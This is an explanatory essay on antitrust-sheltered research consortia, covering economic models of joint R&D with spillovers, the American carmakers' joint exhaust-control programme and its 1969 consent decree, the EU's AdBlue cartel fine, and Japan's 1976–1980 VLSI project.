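# What antitrust-sheltered research consortia achieved, from Japan's VLSI project to frontier AI

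## Why rivals pool research, and what antitrust law fears

A research consortium is an organisation in which several companies, often competitors, fund or carry out research together. Since the 1970s governments have encouraged them by paying part of the cost, relaxing antitrust law (the law that protects competition between companies), or both. In 1976 Japan's government brought the country's leading computer makers into a joint project on very large-scale integrated circuits, the VLSI project. American companies responded in the 1980s with the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) and then SEMATECH, a consortium for chip manufacturing. Congress meanwhile lowered the legal risk of research joint ventures, a broader term for any agreement between companies to do research together, with or without a separate laboratory. By 2026 American lawyers were debating how far competing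 AI companies may cooperate on safety.

Rival companies pool research in the hope of making discoveries sooner or more cheaply than they would separately. The antitrust concern is that competitors who meet to plan research will use the meetings to collude on other matters, or will agree to do less research. Both outcomes are plausible, and similar agreements can lead to either.

### Two chipmakers

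Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, sell competing memory chips. Before either can build its next chip, it must spend $60 million solving three preliminary problems. It then spends $40 million on its own design, which brings in $90 million. Alone, each company would spend $100 million to earn $90 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $70 million and clears $20 million. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, the economists Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang give a similar example without the dollar figures, and point out that in such a case sharing can lead to research that nobody would otherwise have done.

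If each design would instead bring in $120 million, both companies would go ahead alone. They would each solve the same three problems and together spend $200 million. Sharing the research cuts the total to $140 million. The $60 million saved is duplicated research, and the companies learn as much as they would have separately. A fall in research spending after a consortium forms therefore does not prove that the consortium failed.

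Suppose next that Alder solves one of the problems by itself. Birch hires one of Alder's engineers, takes apart a finished chip, and gets half the benefit for almost nothing. That half is a spillover, a benefit of one company's research that reaches others who did not pay for it. Spillovers help Birch and anyone who buys chips, but they weaken Alder's incentive to do the research. An agreement to share the cost can restore that incentive.

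Companies that agree to pool research may still free ride or defect. Free riding means taking the results of shared research while contributing less than one's share of money, people or knowledge. Birch may pay its dues on time but send its second-best engineers to the joint laboratory and keep its best method to itself. Withheld knowledge is harder to detect than unpaid dues, and can go unnoticed for years. Defection is more drastic, and means leaving the joint effort or breaking its terms because acting alone is more profitable. Alder might learn enough in the first two years to finish a chip ahead of Birch, and then leave. If Birch expects this, it has reason to hold back from the first day.

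### What the law forbids and what it weighs

Antitrust enforcers worry most about horizontal cooperation, meaning cooperation between competitors such as Alder and Birch. Vertical cooperation, between a company and its suppliers or customers, usually worries them less because the parties do not sell rival products.

Under the per se rule, American courts treat some horizontal agreements (those between competitors), such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. A plaintiff who proves the agreement need not prove that it did harm, and the companies cannot defend it by showing that the price was reasonable. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to competition. Genuine joint research falls under the rule of reason, but it is hard to tell which collaborations are genuine. The American Antitrust Institute, an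 advocacy group for antitrust enforcement, told the authorities in May 2026 that collaborations between competitors can bring products to market faster, but that some mask per se violations (AAI 2026).

The rule of reason lets courts weigh fewer benefits than its name suggests. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price and defended the ban as a protection for public safety, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. An antitrust expert on the panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case to argue that the authorities may have no power to weigh safety, or any other benefit unrelated to competition, against a loss of competition. A consortium that speeds up research can claim to benefit competition, but one whose members agree to slow down will find that claim much harder to make, however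 good their motives.

Even a company with a good case may prefer to stay away. A successful private plaintiff in an American antitrust case normally receives treble damages, three times the proven loss. Suppose that the joint project is worth $20 million to Alder, and that its lawyers see a 5% chance of a court finding that the venture cost some customer or excluded rival $200 million. Trebled, the award is $600 million and the expected cost $30 million, so Alder declines a project that its own lawyers think 95% safe. With single damages the expected cost is $10 million and Alder joins. (Legal fees come on top. Rule-of-reason cases are long, and the winner pays for experts too.)

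An antitrust shelter is a law or official assurance that reduces this risk, but rarely gives full immunity. The American laws of 1984 and 1993 guarantee research joint ventures the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the authorities qualify for single damages under the U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* (1993). Price fixing remains illegal. A weaker shelter is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. It does not bind private plaintiffs.

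General guidelines offer weaker protection still, and American companies currently lack even those. The two federal antitrust authorities, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026. They were still working on it in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what it should contain. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that legal uncertainty can deter legitimate cooperation against AI security risks, and favour a bill to reduce that uncertainty. Alder's sums suggest that the argument is plausible. But it is hard to tell how much cooperation companies have forgone, because a consortium that never formed leaves little evidence, and a company with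 other reasons to refuse may use antitrust law as an excuse.

### When joint budgets raise research, and when they cut it

Suppose that Alder and Birch still compete in the chip market and agree only on how much research each will do. Will they do more research or less? The best-known answer comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), two economists at Louvain in Belgium. In their model, the companies first choose how much research to do and then, knowing each other's costs, choose how much to produce.

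If the two together produce the quantity Q, the market price is P = a − Q. Company i does an amount of research x_i and its rival does x_j. Company i can then make each unit at a cost of

A − x_i − b x_j

where A is the unit cost without any research and b is the spillover, between 0 (the rival's work is of no use to company i) and 1 (it is as useful as company i's own). Research costs g x²/2, so each further step costs more than the last.

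In the second stage each company produces the quantity that suits it best, given what the other produces. That quantity is

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − b) x_i + (2b − 1) x_j] / 3

and the company's profit is q_i² minus the cost of its research. The last term in the bracket decides the matter. Birch's research has two effects on Alder: some of it spills over and makes Alder's chips cheaper, and all of it makes Birch's chips cheaper, so that Birch sells more and takes business from Alder. When b is below one half the loss of business outweighs the spillover, (2b − 1) is negative, and Birch's research harms Alder. Above one half it helps.

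A company acting alone ignores what its research does to the other. It gives its own research the weight (2 − b) and chooses

x = (a − A)(2 − b) / [4.5g − (2 − b)(1 + b)]

Companies that set their budgets to maximise joint profit add the effect on the partner, (2b − 1), which brings the weight to (1 + b). Each then chooses

x = (a − A)(1 + b) / [4.5g − (1 + b)²]

The two weights are equal at b = 0.5. Below that point, the partners agree to do less research because they see it mainly as a way of taking customers from each other. They agree to do more when b is above 0.5, because they then see research mainly as benefiting each other.

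With a − A = 10 and g = 4, joint budgets cut each company's research from about 1.19 to 0.66 when the spillover is 0.1, but raise it from about 0.69 to 1.32 when the spillover is 0.9. The table also shows total output and two further arrangements that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin work out: full collusion, in which the companies also fix output together, and the choice that would be best for companies and customers combined.

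| Arrangement | Research per company, b = 0.1 | Total output, b = 0.1 | Research per company, b = 0.9 | Total output, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research, separate output | 1.19 | 7.54 | 0.69 | 7.54 |
| Joint research budgets, separate output | 0.66 | 7.15 | 1.32 | 8.34 |
| Joint research and joint output | 0.74 | 5.41 | 1.53 | 6.46 |
| Best for society | 1.62 | 11.78 | 4.33 | 18.22 |

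More output lowers the price, so customers gain from joint budgets when spillovers are high and lose when they are low. Joint budgets raise profit per company by about 5% in both cases, from 13.27 to 13.90 at a spillover of 0.9 and from 11.37 to 11.91 at a spillover of 0.1. Rivals' eagerness to pool their research, even when they must pay to do so, is therefore poor evidence that research will increase.

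Full collusion is the awkward row. At high spillovers it yields the most research of any arrangement the companies would choose, because partners who control the price keep more of what the research earns. It also yields the least output. An official who judged a consortium by its laboratory alone would give the colluders the prize. (The 1988 article in fact placed full collusion second only to the social optimum for research at low spillovers as well. That was a slip, an inequality the wrong way round, which d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) put right in an erratum of the same title: at low spillovers companies acting wholly alone do more research than colluders, as the table shows.)

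The model assumes that research partners still compete on price. Later theorists doubted this, with some reason. Companies that share results end up with similar costs, which makes it easier to agree on a common price. A joint laboratory also gives each partner something to lose, so the partners can threaten to end the venture if one of them undercuts the others. Regular meetings also give them an opportunity to exchange figures that competitors should not share.

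The same formulas show how fragile an honest agreement is. At the spillover of 0.9, each company has pledged to do 1.32 of research. If Birch secretly does only 0.72, its profit rises from 13.90 to 14.56, while Alder's falls to 12.60, less than the 13.27 it would have earned with no agreement. At low spillovers, the partners have agreed to hold research down, so the temptation is to secretly do more, which would benefit customers.

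### Sharing results is a different thing from sharing a budget

So far Alder and Birch have coordinated how much research each does, while knowledge has leaked between them at the same rate as before. They could also share all their findings. In the model, this raises the spillover between them to 1, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin give integrated laboratories as one way to do it.

According to *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992), companies that share all their results but set their research budgets separately improve their technology less than companies that do not cooperate at all, and they charge higher prices. If everything one company learns goes straight to its rival, research gives it no advantage over that rival, so it spends less on research. The best results come from partners who share what they find and also set their budgets together.

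The Louvain formulas give the same pattern. With an initial spillover of 0.1, separate research lowers each company's unit cost by 1.31. Full sharing with separate budgets lowers it by 1.25, and sharing with joint budgets lowers it by 2.86. Joint budgets without sharing lower it least, by 0.72, but which arrangement comes last depends on how money turns into knowledge in the model. In their summary of the theoretical literature, Flamm and Wang rank sharing without joint budgets last at every level of spillover.

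For a real consortium, then, it matters a good deal whether members commit to a budget or contribute what they please. By Flamm and Wang's reading of the theory, a joint venture raises the industry's effective research (the research each company can use, from whatever source) if members commit to a budget, but free riding lowers it if they don't.

The kind of research members choose also matters. The 1990 erratum suggests that spillovers are larger for general, "precompetitive" research, the stage before anyone has a product to sell, than for the development of a particular product. They are probably also larger where competitors sell a standardised product, because one maker can easily use another's improvements. On this reasoning, joint budgets do the most good in basic research on something like a memory chip, and the most harm in the last stages of development, when little of what a company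 learns reaches its rivals. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin name the VLSI project and MCC as examples of precompetitive cooperation, but whether their members kept to that stage is a historical question.

*Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) found that splitting a single industry-wide venture into rival ventures can, in some circumstances, give customers lower prices. Where splitting helps, exactly two ventures are best. Partners within each venture still share and coordinate their research, but they compete with the other venture.

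### What the models leave out

The Louvain economists called their own analysis "very partial", and it has large gaps. The models generally assume that every company in the industry joins. Real consortia have outsiders, who may get the results without paying for them, or may be smaller rivals whom the members deliberately excluded. The basic models also leave out public funding. With a matching subsidy, each dollar that members put into the laboratory can buy more than a dollar's worth of research, which may make a project attractive to companies that would otherwise have refused it.

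A public subsidy for research may make sense even where no knowledge leaks. Flamm and Wang recall the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that even an inventor with a perfect patent may collect less than the invention is worth to society, because he cannot charge each user the most that user would pay. But later economists showed that companies racing for a patent can spend too much on research, which makes it harder to settle whether the public should pay.

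The basic models are least realistic about secrecy, because they treat the spillover as a fixed number. In practice companies choose it, by deciding whom to send to the joint laboratory and what those people may discuss. A consortium may also raise the spillover from its members' private research by putting their engineers in touch. Most members continue that private research alongside the joint work, which the basic models do not allow. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two competitors that do both. Joint research takes between 20% and 80% of their total research, with a larger share where spillovers are larger, and joint and private research reinforce each other. If that is right, a consortium need not replace its members' private research.

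The theory explains why pooling research might work and when it might do harm, but it cannot show which conditions held in Japan in 1976 or in Texas in 1988.

### The missing comparison

Measuring what a consortium achieved requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so every estimate of a consortium's effect must assume or infer it.

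Comparing the years before and after a consortium forms is usually a bad way to judge its effect, because consortia tend to form when an industry is already in trouble or already changing. SEMATECH began in what Flamm and Wang call "a perceived crisis". If Alder and Birch join forces in the worst year of a slump and prosper three years later, the cause may be the consortium, but it may also be the end of the slump, a change in the exchange rate, or a new product that each was already developing before they joined.

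Comparing members with outsiders accounts for the slump, which hits both, but companies choose whether to join. If a third chipmaker, Cedar, stays out, it may be because it is ahead and has nothing to learn, or because it is failing and cannot afford the dues. Either way, its later results are a poor guide to how Alder would have fared alone. Cedar may also pick up the consortium's findings through suppliers and former colleagues, in which case the gap between members and outsiders understates what the research was worth. If the members instead grew by taking Cedar's customers, the gap overstates what the industry gained.

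Anyone judging a consortium must also choose what to count. Research spending is the easiest measure to find in company accounts, but it can mislead badly. If ten members would each have spent a dollar on the same project, sharing it cuts the industry's spending from ten dollars to one, with no loss of knowledge. Patents, costs and market shares measure results more directly, but more things influence them.

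The sheltered cases, which supply most of the evidence, are Japan's VLSI project, MCC, SEMATECH and the joint ventures registered under the American laws of 1984 and 1993. Two other cases serve as comparisons because neither was a sheltered industry consortium. American carmakers pooled their research on exhaust controls in the 1950s and 1960s with no special law to protect them. The Human Genome Project was publicly funded science, and during its race with the company Celera, open and private research tackled the same task at the same time, which is the closest this history comes to a visible counterfactual. The most recent case is cooperation among frontier AI companies, those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. What shelter they need, if any, was still disputed in late 2026.

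## The carmakers' joint research on exhaust controls, 1953-1969

American carmakers researched pollution controls together for sixteen years, and Justice Department lawyers came to believe that they had done so to delay their development. The programme, which had no antitrust shelter, shows how terms that look like ordinary research cooperation can delay a technology.

The research began with smog in Los Angeles. In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, filled a plexiglass chamber with gasoline vapour, nitrogen oxides and ozone, shone ultraviolet light on the mixture, and produced an irritating haze like the one outside. The carmakers had denied that cars contributed to air pollution, but now accepted that they did and passed the problem to their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built nearly all American cars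 and trucks. They agreed to do joint research in 1953, according to the history website The Pop History Dig. A committee of project engineers from the companies reported to the engineering vice-presidents, who reported to a board of company presidents and chairmen.

Much of the evidence comes from a confidential memorandum in which Justice Department lawyers recommended criminal charges after a grand jury inquiry. Congressman Phillip Burton placed the memorandum in the Congressional Record (1971). Its letters and minutes are good evidence of what executives intended, but the prosecutors chose them, and the companies' lawyers had no chance to cross-examine the witnesses.

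The carmakers had a respectable argument for working together. James Zeder, a Chrysler vice-president, said in 1955 that competition usually brought the fastest progress, but that companies could solve a problem sooner by sharing knowledge and work when the public interest was at stake. At a meeting of the association's patent committee that April, a member named Willits asked whether the companies would get further by competing. The committee decided that public relations required concerted action.

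### How the cross-licence removed the reward for being first

The carmakers' cross-licensing agreement took effect on 1 July 1955, and they extended it in 1960 and 1965. Each company gave the others free use of its patents on certain kinds of pollution control, and all of them had to exchange their technical data. If one bought a patent from an outsider for more than $300, the others could use it by paying a share of the price. The companies also had an understanding that they would announce any device together and fit it from the same date, which their engineering vice-presidents reaffirmed in January 1958.

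A carmaker might spend $10 million developing an exhaust-control device that adds $20 to the cost of a car. Buyers would not pay extra for it, since it makes the car no faster and no better looking, so the device would earn money only if a state made such devices compulsory. If the carmaker had developed it alone, it could then charge its rivals a royalty. At $5 on each of 500,000 cars a year, the royalty would repay the research in four years. The carmaker could instead keep the device to itself and sell cars in that state while its rivals caught up.

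Under the carmakers' terms, the inventor earns no royalty. Rivals receive the technical data, so they can start work on the same device, and the common installation date removes any lead the inventor has left. The joint announcement also denies the inventor the publicity. It has spent $10 million and has no advantage over companies that spent nothing. It may have harmed itself, because a working device gives legislators a reason to require one, and the inventor must then add $20 to every car it sells in California. Meanwhile, a company that has done no research need not fear that a rival will shut it out of the state.

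People in the industry understood this. Charles Heinen, who ran Chrysler's pollution work, repeatedly told colleagues that no company should gain a competitive advantage from solving the problem. Donald Diggs, of the chemical company Du Pont, wrote in 1962 that the carmakers' only incentive was to "just barely solve the problem at the minimum cost". The incentive would have been weak even without the cross-licence. Lloyd Withrow, head of the fuels department at General Motors, wrote that exhaust controls made no business sense unless a law required them. The only remaining commercial motive was to be ready before the others when such a law came, and the cross-licence weakened it.

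According to a 1962 American Motors letter comparing the member companies' research spending, General Motors spent far more than the others. The companies kept separate research budgets but shared their results, which is close to the arrangement that did worse than no cooperation at all in the model of Kamien and colleagues. The carmakers' agreement on dates went further than anything in that model.

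The terms also affected inventors outside the industry. If one carmaker licensed an outsider's patent, the others could have it at the same royalty. William Scherer, who managed the association's patent department, agreed before the grand jury that an inventor who accepted ten cents a car from the first company could not get more from the second. He added that the inventor would sell far more units. That is a fair point, but inventors normally get a good price by having buyers bid against each other, and these buyers had agreed not to compete.

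### The crankcase valve

Before cars had emission controls, about a quarter of their pollution escaped from the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft. Evaporating fuel accounted for another 15% to 25%, and the exhaust for the rest. In 1959 engineers at General Motors found that they could control most of the crankcase fumes with a valve that army vehicles had carried since before the Second World War to keep out mud and sand.

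The valve fell outside the 1955 cross-licence, so General Motors could have fitted it alone and advertised the fact. Instead the companies widened the cross-licence in 1960 to cover crankcase and evaporation controls, and all fitted the valve to their 1961 models in California. They presented this as a voluntary contribution to clean air. An American Motors memorandum from November 1959 gives other reasons for announcing the valve before the tests were complete. It would cost the customer only about $10, and the announcement might slow state regulation of the exhaust.

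The companies waited to fit the valve to cars sold in the rest of the country. In January 1961 a committee of the association polled its members on fitting it to all 1962 models. American Motors and Studebaker-Packard were willing. A Ford engineer saw no obstacle, since Ford already sold the valve nationwide as an option. The chief engineer of Chevrolet, a division of General Motors, wrote that his division could do it if company policy demanded, "but we would not willingly do so". None of the companies fitted it as standard that year. Senator Maurine Neuberger threatened legislation in May 1961, and in December the board agreed to make the valve standard on the 1963 models.

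This delay of one model year is the clearest in the affair. The 1963 valve was the same one Californians already had, so engineering cannot explain the wait. The industry said it waited because only California had shown a need for the valve.

A second episode cost less time. In December 1962 California's Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board adopted a test that only an improved, fully closed crankcase system could pass. The companies agreed to resist until the 1965 models. One Chrysler engineer told his superior that, because of the company's commitment to the industry, Chrysler could do nothing more by itself. The state insisted, and the companies fitted the closed system from 1 January 1964. At most, the resistance gained them the first few months of the 1964 model year. (Errol Gay, a consultant whom the prosecutors called an apologist for the industry, testified that the carmakers could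 have done it before 1938.)

### Four devices from outside the industry

Exhaust controls cost more, and California required them under an unusual law. Once the board had certified any two devices, carmakers had about a year to fit controls to all new cars sold in the state. They could therefore delay the requirement as long as nobody submitted a device that passed.

Chrysler had a candidate exhaust control, the Cleaner Air Package, perhaps as early as 1960. It consisted mainly of adjustments to the carburettor, the distributor and the spark timing. When Diggs asked Heinen in 1961 why Chrysler did not apply for certification, Heinen replied that the rest of the industry would punish the company. Chrysler applied in 1963, and in 1964 it delivered about 1,000 cars with the package to Los Angeles County, whose officials preferred to buy cleaner cars. The other carmakers regarded this as a breach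 of the agreement. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, wrote in February 1964 that Chrysler was "playing us as suckers", getting the publicity and the sales while giving up nothing.

Customers stood to gain from Chrysler's defection because the carmakers' joint effort was to hold back on exhaust controls. Chrysler soon rejoined the others. In March 1964 the association announced that its members would aim to meet California's exhaust standard with their 1967 models. But a confidential Ford memorandum that June set an internal target of the 1966 models and recommended keeping 1967 as "our public posture".

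On 17 June 1964 the board certified four devices, all from companies outside the car industry. Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* listed the makers, which had worked in pairs: American Machine and Foundry with Chromalloy, Arvin with Universal Oil Products, W. R. Grace with Norris-Thermador, and Walker with American Cyanamid. Two of the pairs had applied in the first half of 1961, according to the board's resolutions, published by the California Air Resources Board. Less than three weeks after the certification, the carmakers said they would fit their own systems to the 1966 models. General Motors, Ford and American Motors chose to pump air into the hot exhaust so that it burned more completely, and Chrysler chose its package.

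Chrysler nearly had a finished system by June 1964, when its engineers said they could equip even the 1965 models. The other carmakers had more to do. General Motors had described its air-injection system in a public paper in March 1962 but still lacked a suitable pump at the start of 1964. A crash programme that began early that year produced one in five or six months, so the company could have been ready much sooner had it wanted to be. California also helped the carmakers by exempting some combinations of engine and transmission, though these made up less than 4% of the cars.

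The outside suppliers won none of this business for the 1966 models. The prosecutors looked for a boycott but found none. J. B. Askew, the board's chairman, testified that the carmakers' systems worked better than the certified catalytic devices. The board had approved those devices, despite its doubts, to force the carmakers to act. The prosecutors also investigated a claim that General Motors had bought 25% more valves from TRW, a parts supplier, as a reward for slowing its own pollution research. According to the records, these purchases rose about 19% in 1960, matching the rise in the industry's car sales.

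### The suit and the settlement

The Justice Department brought a civil suit against the association and the four largest carmakers on 10 January 1969, although the memorandum had proposed a criminal case. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the government alleged that the carmakers had acted on exhaust controls only because outsiders had developed similar devices, and that they had used the cross-licence to limit what they paid for outside patents. Fifteen states made similar charges in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that the companies had agreed to remove all competition in the research, manufacture and installation of pollution controls, to install them only on common dates, and to restrict publicity. The charges include both crankcase episodes.

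The companies denied any wrongdoing. Chrysler told Time that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, and the industry said its cooperation had advanced the technology. Some evidence supports the companies. The California board recorded in 1964 that General Motors and Ford had "actively cooperated" with the state. Scherer told the grand jury that common dates sometimes pushed slower companies to fit a device before they felt ready, but he conceded that the dates could also hold back faster ones. John Caplan, a senior researcher at General Motors, thought in 1965 that he could easily refute the charge that the industry had neglected research, but he found it harder to answer the charge that it applied the results only under pressure from legislators and the public.

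The parties settled without a trial, so no court decided who was right. The judge entered the consent decree on 29 October 1969, with no finding of fact or admission by the companies. It barred them from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). A later version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), forbade agreements to delay installation but expressly allowed otherwise lawful joint research. It also required the carmakers to license the old cross-licensed patents to anyone who asked, without charging royalties of their own.

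### How much delay the evidence supports

The documents are strong evidence that the companies meant to delay exhaust controls, but weaker evidence that they delayed them by much. The crankcase valve reached most of the country a year late. Chrysler's exhaust package reached ordinary Californian buyers perhaps a year later than it could have, or more than a year if Heinen's early confidence in it was justified. For General Motors and Ford, even a year's delay is uncertain.

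The longer delays are harder to blame on the agreement. In 1958 a researcher at General Motors published measurements of how much fuel escaped by evaporation from the carburettor, and the company later patented a way to control it. General Motors did not decide that it needed to develop such devices until September 1964, when California was about to set limits. But a carmaker with no agreement would also have faced buyers who did not want to pay for the device. William Gay, an engineer at Ford, said in 1963 that if General Motors and Chrysler did not control their exhaust, Ford could do nothing and still compete. On that view, carmakers needed regulation to make them act, and competition alone would have achieved little.

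Los Angeles County is the best evidence on the other side. Once the county, a large customer, cared about exhaust, Chrysler competed for its order, and Ford offered it cleaner cars the following year. This suggests competition could work when someone was willing to reward it. A company that acted alone also showed regulators what was possible. Diggs thought in July 1964 that Ford and General Motors would find it hard to wait until 1967 if Chrysler won certification. The agreement probably did most of its harm by discouraging such examples, but nobody can say how many months of delay that caused. Private plaintiffs who sued after the government did not try to. In its 1973 opinion, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the court noted the plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue.

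Even a one-year delay mattered because cars stay on the road for years. Most cars in the Los Angeles basin still had no exhaust controls in 1969, according to newspaper articles that a congressman placed in the Congressional Record (1969), and experts expected the air to stay dirty until about 1980. But earlier controls would have had a drawback, because the first systems reduced hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by burning fuel more completely, which produced more nitrogen oxides. Nitrogen oxide emissions in the county rose by 66% between 1960 and 1969, partly because of these systems and partly because there were more cars.

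### Diesel exhaust in Europe

Forty years later, five German carmakers agreed to limit competition over removing nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Many diesel cars inject a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, where a catalyst uses it to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Injecting more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner, but the driver must then refill the AdBlue tank more often, or the carmaker must find room for a larger one.

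Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche held regular technical meetings about these systems. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance between refills, and reached a common understanding of an average car's AdBlue consumption. Each could then be confident that its rivals would not sell a much cleaner car. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) dates this conduct from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for competition, told EU Reporter and other outlets that the companies had the technology to reduce emissions beyond the legal standard but had avoided competing to use it fully.

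The Commission accepted some of what the engineers had discussed. It told the companies they could standardise the AdBlue tank's filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. Such work lets all drivers use the same pumps and lets the companies avoid duplicating effort, while each company remains free to decide how clean its cars will be.

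The companies admitted their part and settled. The Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, was fined €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before fined companies solely for restricting a technical development, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021), and it reduced the fines by 20% because the offence was new. European law, like the American per se rule, prohibits some agreements without proof of their effects, so the Commission did not have to prove how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been. Its decision is therefore firm evidence that the companies had an agreement, but it does not measure the pollution the agreement caused.

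## Japan's VLSI project, 1976-1980

Unlike American carmakers, who chose to pool their research, Japan's largest computer makers did so reluctantly, because their government made it a condition of a subsidy. Between 1976 and 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba worked together on very large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for fitting as many as a million transistors on a silicon chip. Within a few years Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, and many Americans concluded that the project was the reason.

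### The fear of IBM

In the spring of 1974, an unsigned document of 40 to 50 pages reached the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), the telephone monopoly NTT and the computer makers. It claimed that IBM would soon build its Future System computers around chips holding a megabit of memory, about a million bits. Japanese companies were still developing 16K chips, which hold about 16,000 bits.

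Tanimitsu (1997), in *超LSI国家プロジェクト* ("The VLSI National Project"), says the information had leaked from an antitrust suit against IBM and that a Fujitsu director and two NTT research managers had circulated it. Fransman (1990), in *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980*, instead traces it to a senior NTT man who visited IBM in 1975 and saw what he took for a megabit chip. IBM never carried out the plan, but the Japanese companies had good reason to fear it. IBM had 62% of the world computer market, while the six Japanese makers together had about 3%. They were also about to lose their protection at home, because Japan had promised to open its computer market to foreign products and investment in stages between December 1975 and April 1976.

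NTT acted first, signing a development agreement with Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC in February 1975 and planning to spend 20 billion yen over three years, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *IBM's Future System and NTT's Response*. The museum's *64Kb DRAMの研究開発* ("Research and Development of the 64Kb DRAM") lists a 64K DRAM among the targets. Each company could use any technique it liked, as long as the chip met NTT's specifications. The Finance Ministry disliked paying for similar research twice, and that summer NTT agreed to cooperate with MITI on chips for computers. But NTT also continued its own work. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) describes a set of NTT projects running in parallel with MITI's.

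Accounts differ on who first proposed that the companies work together. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, credits politicians in the governing Liberal Democratic Party, who thought Japan had too many computer makers to compete with IBM. Shimura (2016), in *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*, credits Shoji Tanaka, a University of Tokyo professor who called for a joint effort in December 1974. Nobody credits the companies, which wanted subsidies and the freedom to make their own decisions. MITI had already sorted the six computer makers into three pairs, but even paired companies had cooperated little. The new plan left out the weakest of the six, Oki Electric. An early version also left out Mitsubishi, whose president went to the ministry day after day to ask for a place.

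### The research association and the law

The companies formed a research association under the 1961 Act on Research and Development Partnerships concerning Mining and Manufacturing Technology. *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021) describes an earlier association, which Fujitsu, Oki and NEC formed in 1962 to design a large computer with up to 350 million yen in subsidies. The computer never went on sale, but the companies used some of the technology in their own products and gained experience of sharing it. An association also gave the government a single recipient for its money, which helped MITI because the Finance Ministry was reluctant to give grants to individual companies.

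It is less clear how far the law protected members from Japan's own antitrust statute, the Antimonopoly Act. Neither Sakakibara nor Tanimitsu mentions an exemption for research associations. Other Japanese laws explicitly provided for cooperation. One from 1971 let the government direct companies in chosen electronics and machinery industries to act jointly on matters such as product standards. MITI's sponsorship probably gave the VLSI companies most of their protection. The ministry had brought them together, decided who could join and paid part of the cost, so Japan was unlikely to prosecute them for taking part.

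Two features of the plan also reduced the danger of collusion. The companies were to share research on chips but compete freely in computers, and the project was to end after four years. Sakakibara thinks the time limit helped keep joint research from turning into collusion over products.

American courts judged genuine joint research under the rule of reason. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan therefore overstates the contrast with these associations when it says that US antitrust law prohibited joint development between private companies. But a Japanese company with a ministry's backing had much less to worry about than an American one facing treble damages.

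### How much of the work was joint

The project cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million at Sakakibara's exchange rate). The government supplied about 29 billion, and each company paid about 8 billion. Sakakibara describes the government's share as interest-free loans that the companies had to repay. If so, the subsidy was worth less than 29 billion yen.

The association had one joint laboratory and two group laboratories. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi owned one of the group laboratories, Computer Development Laboratories. NEC and Toshiba owned the other, NEC-Toshiba Information Systems. Tanimitsu, who worked at Mitsubishi Electric before he became an academic, gives the staff of each:

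| Laboratory | Staff in the first year | Staff at full size | Share at full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | 54 | 100 | 11% |
| Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi | 65 | 400 | 46% |
| NEC and Toshiba | 186 | 370 | 43% |

The famous joint laboratory, where rivals worked side by side, therefore employed only about one in nine of the project's people. The rest worked in group laboratories scattered among the companies, and Sakakibara found that little information passed between these laboratories. Neither he nor Tanimitsu divides the budget between the joint and group laboratories. The joint laboratory's share of the money may have been larger than its share of the staff, because it built costly experimental machines, but the companies' own laboratories bought expensive equipment too.

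The companies had asked for a joint laboratory that was as small as possible and confined to basic research, with most of the work done in their own laboratories. MITI wanted a large one, partly because it had to justify the subsidy to the public. Tanimitsu thinks the ministry got most of what it wanted, but judging by the staff numbers, the companies seem to have got at least as much.

### Making rivals work together

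Yasuo Tarui, a semiconductor researcher from MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory, ran the joint laboratory, and Masato Nebashi, a retired MITI official, ran the association. The companies took about half a year to agree on a site, which was part of NEC's research centre in Kawasaki. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) reports that the association gave the laboratory its own entrance and dining room to stop NEC from benefiting.

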